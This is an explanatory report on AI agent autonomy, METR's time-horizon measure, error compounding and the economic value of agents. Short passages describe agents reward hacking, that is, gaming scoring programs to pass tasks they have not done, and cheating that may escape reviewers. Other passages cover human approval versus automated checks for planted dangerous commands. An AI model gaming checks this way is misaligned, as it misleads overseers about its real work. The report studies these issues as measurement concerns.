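# Agent Autonomy, Long Tasks and the Economic Value of Frontier AI

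## What would it mean for autonomy to limit the value of AI?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Many people know them as chatbots, which answer one message at a time. Companies also sell them as agents, which use tools to pursue a goal over many steps, acting through software or a robot body. An agent's autonomy is how much of a task it completes to an acceptable standard without human help or correction.

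Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's API for developers. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, a figure Anthropic treats as an upper bound. People disagree about whether this involvement limits the economic value of AI, partly because they mean different things by "autonomy" and "value".

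To produce a monthly financial report, for example, an accountant at a small company gathers the month's bank transactions and invoices, sorts each payment into a category, compares the ledger with the bank statement and investigates anything that doesn't match. Then the accountant draws up the accounts and writes the owner a page on what changed. A person can do all of this without AI, or can use AI and direct, check or repair its output, which is called supervised use. An agent can also do all of the work and send the report without anyone checking it.

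### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a ledger. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

For the financial report, the scaffold sends the model the instruction, a list of available tools (read a file, query the accounting software, run a calculation, send an email) and a record of everything so far. The model responds with a request to use one tool, perhaps to fetch October's bank transactions. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back, so the model's next request can depend on that result. The loop runs until the model produces a finished report or a question, or reaches a limit on time or text. A robot runs a similar loop with cameras and motors.

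Success therefore depends on the combination of model, scaffold and tools, and an agent may fail because it lacks a decent tool. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, suspected that the scaffolds in several tests of paid work were limiting the models' performance. In one test the agents worked on a Linux desktop, where Photoshop does not run, so they had to use a weaker image editor.

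### Steps, tasks, projects and jobs

A step is one action in the loop, such as looking up an invoice. A task is a unit of work with a result that someone can judge, such as matching October's ledger to the bank statement. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, uses a stricter definition in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It requires a task to be a coherent unit that can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

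By that standard, sorting two thousand payments into categories is mostly a large number of tiny tasks. Finding out why the ledger is $312 short is different, because each discovery changes where to look next. Long-horizon work is like the ledger search on a larger scale, with many dependent steps that cannot be split into separate short tasks.

It is unclear how much human work is long-horizon in this sense. Cotra (2026) argued in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that human work seems to get easier to divide as it gets longer. Two people could hardly split the hour of thought it takes to debug one failing test, but a software project of many person-months may consist of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, an agent that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to handle projects of any size if other agents manage it. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing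 a six-month project into self-contained pieces might itself take two months.

A project is a set of tasks that together produce something a client will pay for. Brand and Burnham describe the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects. Freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each project, and clients paid an average of about $600. One of the longest, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, took 60 hours.

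A job is a continuing role. An accountant, for example, chases late payments, deals with the auditor and remembers that one supplier tends to bill twice. METR warns against reading its results as forecasts about jobs, partly because its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and partly because the people it compares AI with are closer to new hires than to employees who know the company. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored almost perfectly on tests of paid work, jobs would change rather than disappear, and people would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

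### Ability, running time and permission

People use "autonomy" to mean what an agent can do unaided, how long it runs, or what its users let it do. An agent can easily have a high degree of one and a low degree of another.

The usual measure of ability is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50%. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that the agent runs for five hours. The method is harder to apply to current models. The full title of the METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

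How long an agent runs is a poor guide to its ability. In early 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest 0.1% of stretches had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of that period, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take human experts nearly five hours. A faster model would work for shorter stretches without being any less able, and an agent stuck in a loop would run for longer.

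People choose how much an agent is permitted to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to act without its user, and shows how one model, with the same abilities, can work at five levels. For the financial report, the accountant might run the process and call on the agent for a formula (operator), split the work with it (collaborator), answer its questions about odd payments (consultant), step in only when it gets stuck or wants to do something risky (approver), or watch it work, ready to shut it off (observer).

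Companies already require approval for some tasks that an employee is fully able to do alone, as Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework written at ExxonMobil. They expect most business agents to stay at levels where people do the work, give the instructions or supervise the actions. The level depends largely on whether anyone can undo a mistake. People can reverse an agent's change to a code repository, for example, but not a command to a running chemical process.

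Permission can also change suddenly. In August 2026 Anthropic switched the default on most Claude Code plans from a person approving each action to an automated check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97% of requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer unattended runs, and the testers were not working on their own code. Still, the experiment suggests that not every click on "approve" should count as supervision.

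Anthropic argued in February that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. The stronger evidence is that the longest runs grew smoothly across model releases, whereas gains in ability alone would have produced jumps. The comparison with METR's five hours is weaker because, as Anthropic acknowledges, METR's figure measures human working time and Anthropic's measures machine running time.

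In this report, "autonomy" means what an AI agent is able to do on its own, and "permission" means what people allow it to do. Usage varies among other authors. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

### What counts as economic value

The economic value of AI is the benefit that people and firms get from using it, less what it costs to supply. No single statistic captures that. With some invented prices, the financial report might cost the following:

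| | Person alone | Person with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant's hours | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Labor cost at $50 an hour | $1,000 | $400 | $0 |
| Payment to the AI company | $0 | $20 | $30 |
| Total cost | $1,000 | $420 | $30 |

The customer saves $600 in labor costs with a person in charge and $1,000 without one, while the AI company receives $20 or $30 in revenue. Neither the savings nor the revenue measures the change in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces. Output can rise if the accountant spends the twelve spare hours on work for another client. If the accountant sits idle, the company has the same report and more profit, but the economy has produced nothing extra.

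Some of the benefit has no price at all. An owner who gets the report a week early may avoid a bad purchase, and no statistician will trace that to the software. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, describes research by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie in which accountants using generative AI finished monthly statements 7.5 days sooner than those using traditional methods, and kept more detailed records. (Better-run firms may also have been quicker to adopt AI, which would flatter the comparison.)

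The table leaves out the cost of errors, so the agent alone looks cheapest. Suppose that a wrong report costs the company $5,000 if nobody catches it, that the agent gets the report wrong with probability *e*, and that a supervising accountant catches every mistake. The agent alone then costs $30 + $5,000*e* on average, against $420 for supervised use, so it is cheaper only if *e* is below 7.8%. If a mistake costs $20,000, the threshold falls to just under 2%. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its time horizons, likewise wrote that when reliability is critical and checking is hard, some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%.

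Because real supervisors miss some mistakes, supervision pays for itself when *e* × *c* × the cost of a mistake exceeds the $390 that supervision adds, where *c* is the share of the agent's mistakes that the accountant catches. In Choi and Xie's research, senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept output the software had flagged as uncertain. So whether the same agent is worth supervising could depend on an office's staff.

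Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* describes a test that bears on whether an agent can do the report alone. Penrose Labs asked popular models to close the books of a real business, and they failed. The test predates the current models, so it is weak evidence of what they can do.

### Three versions of the claim

"Autonomy limits the value of AI" can mean at least three things:

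1. AI creates little value without autonomy (the strong version).
2. Autonomy limits only the value that comes from replacing labor (the labor version).
3. Autonomy limits how fast value arrives, whatever the eventual amount (the speed version).

Few people defend the strong version outright. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, came close in Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026), predicting that within a year answering questions would be "the least useful thing AI can do" and that assistants acting on people's behalf would take over. But she was ranking uses, and the lowest-ranked use could still be worth a great deal. *Much Ado About Autonomy*, a commentary on agents, argues the opposite, that delegation is enough and companies already profit from agents that are far from independent.

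The strong version would gain support if instructing and checking AI used up the time it saved, so that the accountant's eight hours rose back toward twenty, or if customers tried supervised tools and then dropped them. It loses support when people save time while staying in charge. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed adults, who reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and 53% of those where it did most or all. These are self-reports, and about one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Even so, the 37% figure counts somewhat against the strong version. The higher figure for tasks that AI mostly or fully did is consistent with the weaker versions, though workers may be handing over the tasks that AI does best.

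The labor version of the argument starts from the $400 in the middle column of the table. However cheap the AI becomes, the report cannot cost less than the time of the person checking it. People who fear mass unemployment assume that this minimum cost will disappear. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) divides the argument for mass unemployment into three premises: AI systems become able to complete the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions, employers respond by laying off large numbers of people, and new jobs fail to make up for the losses. Autonomy mainly affects whether the first premise holds.

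If the labor version is right, we should expect employers to cut hours to the floor, and to go below it only once agents can finish the work unaided. But supervised use can replace people too. If AI lets one accountant serve as many clients as two did before, the firm needs one fewer accountant, even though no agent is working alone. In Epoch AI's survey, 20% of workers said that AI now handled at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Epoch AI distinguishes this from the loss of a whole job. The labor version is safer if it is limited to removing the last person from a process.

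The labor version would also be weakened if agents could do the work alone and employers kept people on anyway. When the best systems could do roughly hour-long tasks about half the time, Epoch AI raised a similar puzzle by asking why people were still writing emails, most of which take less than an hour. Underuse may be part of the answer, but Epoch AI's essay mainly points to limits in what the systems could do, which would be consistent with the labor version.

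The speed version is about when AI's value arrives. In the economic model in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), an economy with human-level autonomous agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average than one with only assistive tools. The model assumes such agents exist, so it cannot show when they will arrive. Evidence for the speed version would be output accelerating in fields where agents start finishing work unaided, but not in similar fields where the work still needs human review. Equally fast growth in both would count against it, as would delays that persist after the agents improve.

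An agent's value also does not have to grow as fast as its ability. METR points out that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways. If the accountant used to fix the report four times a month at an hour each, and now does so twice at two hours each, the company has saved none of the accountant's time.

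This evidence is hard to interpret when an agent's ability and permission change together. If a company's bank requires an accountant's signature, that rule limits the company to the savings from supervised use, even if the agent never makes a mistake. The most useful cases are those where only one of the two changes. In a rough example from Anthropic, programmers at its business customers who used the automated check submitted about 25% more code changes for review than those who did not. However, the keenest users may have switched first, and the number of code changes does not measure value directly.

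## How long a task can a software agent finish?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what software agents can do without help. METR's 2025 announcement of the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, gave two reasons for ranking tasks by length. Agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step, and the time a task took human experts strongly predicted whether a model could complete it.

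Hours of human work are also easy to understand, which probably helped the resulting chart spread. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople sharing it and suggesting that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That suggestion goes well beyond what METR measures.

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks. Its main set in 2026 contained 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easier tasks might be to look up a fact, which would take a person about four minutes. Others involve writing a working function or training a classifier, and a typical task of several hours might be to debug a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

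METR then pays people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They average about five years of relevant experience. About four of them usually attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task (the ordinary average would be five). Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

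Before testing an agent, METR tries the model on a small practice set to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, within limits on time and text, for a total of about a thousand runs. Afterwards, METR looks for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets a passing score without properly doing the task. AI models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them and decide whether to change the score.

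Finally, METR fits a curve for each agent that relates the probability of success, *p*, to the time *t* that a task takes a person:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. That happens when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The positive number β sets how far the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. METR picks the values of *h* and β that best fit the agent's successes and failures, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

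Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 at 1.5 hours and 1 to 1 at 12 hours, which is three doublings longer, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.59. At 24 hours, one doubling past the 50% horizon, the odds are 1 to 1.59, or a 39% chance of success. At 96 hours, three doublings past it, they are 1 to 4, or 20%.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
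|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 39% |
| 96 hours | 20% |

The agent can still finish some tasks longer than 12 hours. A company that gave it 96-hour tasks could expect one in five to succeed, which might be worthwhile if failures cost little and are easy to spot. But the curve reaches 98%, the success rate some tasks need before they are worth automating, only for tasks of about two minutes.

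That two-minute figure was calculated, not measured. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, an agent with a 12-hour horizon may be far from able to work reliably for half a day without supervision.

Newer agents do not seem to have closed this gap in relative terms. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's original formula, in which each agent has its own β, with a version that uses the same β for all agents. The shared-β version predicted held-out results better. In that version, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon. METR likewise found very similar trends in the two horizons.

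### What a 50% chance means

GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. That 50% rate combines tasks on which GPT-5 is consistent with tasks on which its results vary. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the others.

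Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, draws on a similar result from Nguyen and Fithian. When an agent attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

If an agent consistently succeeds or fails at the same tasks, a company can learn which ones it handles and give it only those. If the agent matches October's ledger to the bank statement correctly, the accountant has some reason to expect the same in November. If it failed at random on half of all tasks, someone would have to check its work every time.

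This consistency has limits. Zhao cites a reanalysis in which Merlet Echavarría estimated how long a task could be before an agent had only a 50% chance of completing it in all of four attempts. On average across models, that length was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. The 12-hour horizon in the example above would become about 5 hours.

The curve also describes the pattern of success without explaining it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of AI on a collection of math and programming puzzles, calls the logistic curve "a convenient functional form". It compared METR's method with one that assumes success decays exponentially with the time a human needs for the task. The two methods ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. Zhao shows that it is often impossible to tell from a horizon curve alone whether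 an agent's risk of failure rises, falls or stays constant as it works through a task.

### From minutes to a working week

By March 2025, METR had tested models dating back to 2019 on 170 tasks and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the newest models, had a horizon of just under an hour. An exponential trend fitted the results much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

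In January 2026 METR released a larger set of tasks, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The new set added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table shows some of the horizons METR estimated with the new set. The last row comes from Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
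| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The new tasks changed the estimates for existing models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the original GPT-4's fell by 35%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR says this is probably because the added tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new set better overall, but such a large shift from changing some of the tasks is a reason not to read much into small differences in doubling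 time.

By early 2026, METR also had too few tasks that models still failed. To place the 50% point, it needs tasks that an agent fails about as often as it completes. If the agent completes nearly everything, a handful of failures on the longest tasks determine the estimate, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra took the February result as a sign that this guess was too conservative, but did not take the 12 hours literally. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

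METR's solution was to add harder tasks. The update that Kinniment and colleagues published on November 20, 2026 includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier set. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, the results showed that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

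METR's 95% interval for the doubling time, 2.1 to 4.9 months, is wider than it may look. Suppose an agent can do tasks of one working week today. After a year, it could do tasks of about five and a half weeks if the doubling time is 4.9 months, about ten weeks if it is 3.6 months, and about fifty-two weeks, or a full year of work, if it is 2.1 months.

The evidence supports faster growth than in the early years, but it is compatible with a steady pace since 2023, and the update does not clearly show that progress has sped up in the past year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months. METR's original figure was seven months, for 2019 to 2025. Four months is close to the 131 days (about 4.3 months) that METR calculated in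 January 2026 for models since 2023. The new interval for the doubling time excludes seven months but easily includes 131 days.

These gains are clearest where a program can check the answer. According to Newsroom America, the same update found models weaker on work that calls for judgment, such as designing a useful test of AI.

### From METR's tasks to ordinary work

An agent with a one-week horizon usually needs far less than a week to finish a task that would take a person a week. This is partly because agents often write a piece of code in one go instead of by trial and error, and because they need to look up less.

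An agent that can finish week-long tasks on METR's scale could not necessarily do a week of an experienced employee's work, because METR times people who are new to each task. An accountant who knows that one supplier tends to bill twice might find a $312 discrepancy in ten minutes, while an equally skilled outsider might need an afternoon. Finding it would count as an afternoon's task on METR's scale, but an agent that did it would save the company only ten minutes of the accountant's time.

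Most of METR's tasks involve software, where AI has been improving quickly. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If some kind of office work had a horizon 100 times shorter than software, an agent with a 40-hour software horizon would have a 24-minute horizon for that work. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the office horizon would be about two years behind.

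Automatic scoring also overstates agents' abilities. A program can check that new code produces the right output, but a colleague reviewing it might also care whether anyone else could maintain it. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. In its original paper, agents also did worse on "messier" tasks, which are more like ordinary work.

How much worse agents do on real work is disputed. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, quantified the difference using data that OpenAI and Google had released on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, horizons on METR's scale were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those from Google's.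 Naam put the best 80% horizon on METR's scale at 26.7 hours on September 1, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. The internal figure was therefore about 12 minutes.

The comparison is rougher than those ratios suggest. Naam derived the METR horizons in the comparison from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than from METR's own measurements. An 80% horizon is also more sensitive to statistical assumptions than a 50% one. In a reanalysis that Zhao cites, Moss accounted for differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length, and the 80% horizon changed by about a factor of ten. Employees may also ask for things that nobody could do, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks.

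Even if the true ratio were 3 rather than 33, METR's horizons would still overstate what agents can do unaided inside these companies. Whether the gap is growing matters more for the future. If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would catch up with today's benchmark results in about 18 months at the current doubling time. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. If that continues, horizons on METR's tasks could keep growing quickly while the amount of real work that agents finish alone grows slowly. However, four months of data from one company is weak evidence.

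### How accurate are the horizons?

The human times are the weakest part of the measurement, especially for long tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take at least eight hours, and used estimates for the other 26. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR lacked valid measurements for 29% of tasks across the whole set. If the true times for the long tasks were double the estimates, an agent whose horizon fell among those tasks would have a horizon about twice as long.

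Even the measured times may be inaccurate. METR thinks they are probably too long, because its contractors know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. But METR averages only the successful attempts, which could make the times too short. If one person finishes a task in three hours and another gives up after ten, METR records three hours.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much this matters. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's timings were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change how fast the models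 improve.

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. That matters when judging whether an agent can take on a particular 30-hour project, but it is fairly small in a forecast of the next three years.

METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, their times on those tasks would be shorter than a typical expert's, the newest models' horizons would be too low, and the true growth would be faster than METR's figures suggest.

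Undetected cheating, by contrast, raises the measured horizon, because an agent that fools the scoring program gets credit for a task it has not done. A few such passes could make a large difference among the long tasks, where METR has little other data. METR revised or removed some tasks in January 2026 because agents could easily game the scoring. But more capable agents may find ways to cheat that METR's reviewers overlook, so improving the tasks will not necessarily reduce the problem.

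Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption in METR's formula that doubling the human time adds the same amount of difficulty everywhere on the scale. Using METR's results for 26 AI models, they estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared this with how long it took people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. A 30-minute task was only slightly harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Difficulty rose much more between 30 minutes and 5 hours, which is also a tenfold increase in time.

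Between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to an hour, which is about four doublings. Roughly three fall within the flat stretch, where a small improvement in ability produces a large jump in the horizon. Progress since then has been on the steeper part of the scale, so the recent doublings probably represent more improvement than the early ones. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They recommend rechecking the relationship between time and difficulty whenever METR adds longer tasks, but that will be hard to do well with so few human timings for such tasks.

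*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the broader objection that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. Usefulness has no such units either. Suppose an agent's horizon doubles from 20 hours to 40, on a curve as steep as the one in the earlier example. A company that uses it for ten-minute tasks would see the failure rate fall from about 4% to 2.5%, while a company with 30-hour projects would see the success rate rise from 43% to 55%. Which company gains more depends on what a failure costs each.

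## Do agents fail because tasks are long?

Agents succeed less often on METR's tasks that take people longer. One possible reason is that a longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. Another is that tasks that take people a long time tend to include a hard part. A company that wants to hand over work needs to know which reason explains the failures. If small mistakes accumulate, a person could keep most long tasks from failing by checking the work at a few points. If the agent is stuck on one hard part, the company needs someone who can do that part.

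### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has *H* dependent steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, and one wrong step ruins the result. If the errors are independent of each other, the agent's chance of finishing the task correctly is *r* multiplied by itself *H* times:

success = *r*ᴴ

This is error compounding, and it turns small differences in reliability into large ones.

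| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can take on tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Repairing errors works as well as avoiding them. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired error. Its success rate on 100-step tasks is then 90%, compared with 37% if it repaired none.

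Some errors are much easier to notice than others. If an agent preparing the monthly financial report enters a payment twice, the ledger no longer matches the bank statement. If the agent records a laptop purchase under travel expenses, the totals still match, so nothing prompts it to look again.

The formula also assumes that one wrong step makes the whole task fail. An agent that sorts two thousand payments with 99% accuracy will put about twenty in the wrong category, but the owner may not mind. A wrong opening balance is worse, because it carries into every later total.

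### The half-life model

Nobody can count the steps in METR's tasks consistently, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human time instead. Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work that the task would take a person. Success then falls by half over a fixed length of task, as a radioactive sample decays by half over a fixed time:

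*p* = 0.5^(*t* / *h*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *h*, the agent's half-life, is its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work may fail at two. If it has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task, it has only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

For an agent with a 12-hour half-life, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 12 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 3.9 hours. A 96-hour task is eight half-lives long, so the agent would complete 0.4% of such tasks. METR's type of curve gave 20% in the earlier example of an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

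Ord found that the half-life model fit METR's 2025 data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. But the model assumes a constant failure rate, which implies that 80% horizons should be about three times shorter than 50% horizons. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that they were four to six times shorter.

Hamilton (2026) objected that two-day tasks are probably different in kind from two-hour tasks, and fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. With the same 50% horizon *h*, this curve is

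*p* = 0.5^((*t* / *h*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is the half-life model, and when *k* is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every AI model, so Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Ord put the typical *k* at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

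The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

| Human time for the task | Half-life model | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 92% | 82% | 80% |
| 3.9 hours | 80% | 70% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 35% | 39% |
| 96 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 20% |

The half-life model overestimates agents' success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. Choosing between METR's curve and the Weibull curve is harder. According to Ord, METR's curve fits slightly better, but in Hamilton's analysis the Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's did. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that such choices matter more as models complete nearly all the tasks. Correcting one mistake in METR's fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

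An agent's success curve can flatten as tasks get longer even if its risk of failure stays constant within each task, so the curves do not show that agents get safer as they work through a task. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 3 hours for some agent and the other half have a half-life of 48 hours. The agent would complete 45% of 12-hour tasks and 36% of 24-hour tasks. With a single half-life, doubling the task length would square the success rate, so 45% would fall to about 20%. The overall curve flattens because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao has since proved that many horizon curves, including METR's when they are shallow enough, could be mixtures of this sort.

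METR's repeated runs suggest that such differences between tasks are large. If GPT-5 had a single half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes, six attempts at a task of roughly that length would all have the same outcome less than 10% of the time. In METR's results, all six attempts had the same outcome on about two-thirds of these tasks. Much of GPT-5's failure therefore depends on which task it gets, rather than on chance errors during an attempt.

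*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* describes an alternative to the chain of steps. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Similarly, the time a task takes a person, *t*, could serve as the task's difficulty rating, and the agent's horizon, *h*, as the agent's rating. METR's formula already has this form, because the odds of success depend only on the gap between log₂ *h* and log₂ *t*. On this reading, a 24-hour task is harder than a 12-hour one, even if the part the agent fails at would take a person only an hour.

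Zhao tried to separate the two effects using METR's repeated runs. Zhao found no evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, and for several leading models it seemed to rise. But on METR's January 2026 task set, the sign of a rising risk disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human completion times. Zhao also had to assume that the beginning of a long task is as easy as a short task, and could not test this with METR's data because each task comes in only one length.

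### What happens when the same task gets longer

Zhao tested the assumption with chains of arithmetic. The model starts from a number, multiplies it by the first entry in one list, adds the first entry in another, and repeats this with the next entries. Zhao made a 24-step and a 48-step version of each of 100 chains, with the same first 24 steps in both, and ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, eight times on each version.

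The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long version. If errors simply compounded from step to step, these rates would be the same, because the steps are the same. In a later experiment, among runs that were correct through step 18, the model made a mistake on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when the chain ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

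Most of the drop in performance came from the longer lists. When Zhao supplied 48-entry lists but asked for only 24 steps, the model still did worse than with 24-entry lists. The extra entries added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which is tiny compared with the inputs in most long-context research. On a second open model, gpt-oss-20b, about half of the drop came from the longer lists, and most of the rest came from asking for more steps.

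*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that the number of steps causes failure and the length of the context does not. Mittal ran nine models on four kinds of synthetic task, with 10,664 runs in total. In one kind, which is close to bookkeeping, the model had to keep several account balances up to date through a series of transactions. In the others, it had to track a variable among distractions, edit a string, or follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time.

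In three of the four kinds of task, Mittal varied the context separately from the number of steps. The model received its instructions one by one with the full history, one by one with a shortened history, or all in a single message. Each doubling of the number of steps divided the odds of success by about 1.6 with the full history and by about 2.0 with the shortened history. Putting everything in one message lowered success overall but did not clearly change how fast success fell with more steps.

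A shorter context therefore made performance worse, which is a warning to companies that trim an agent's history to save money. But this does not show that long contexts are harmless, because trimming also removed the model's record of its own work, which it may have needed. Zhao's longer lists added material for the model to search through without removing anything. Both results make sense if agents do worse whenever the information for the next step is missing or harder to find.

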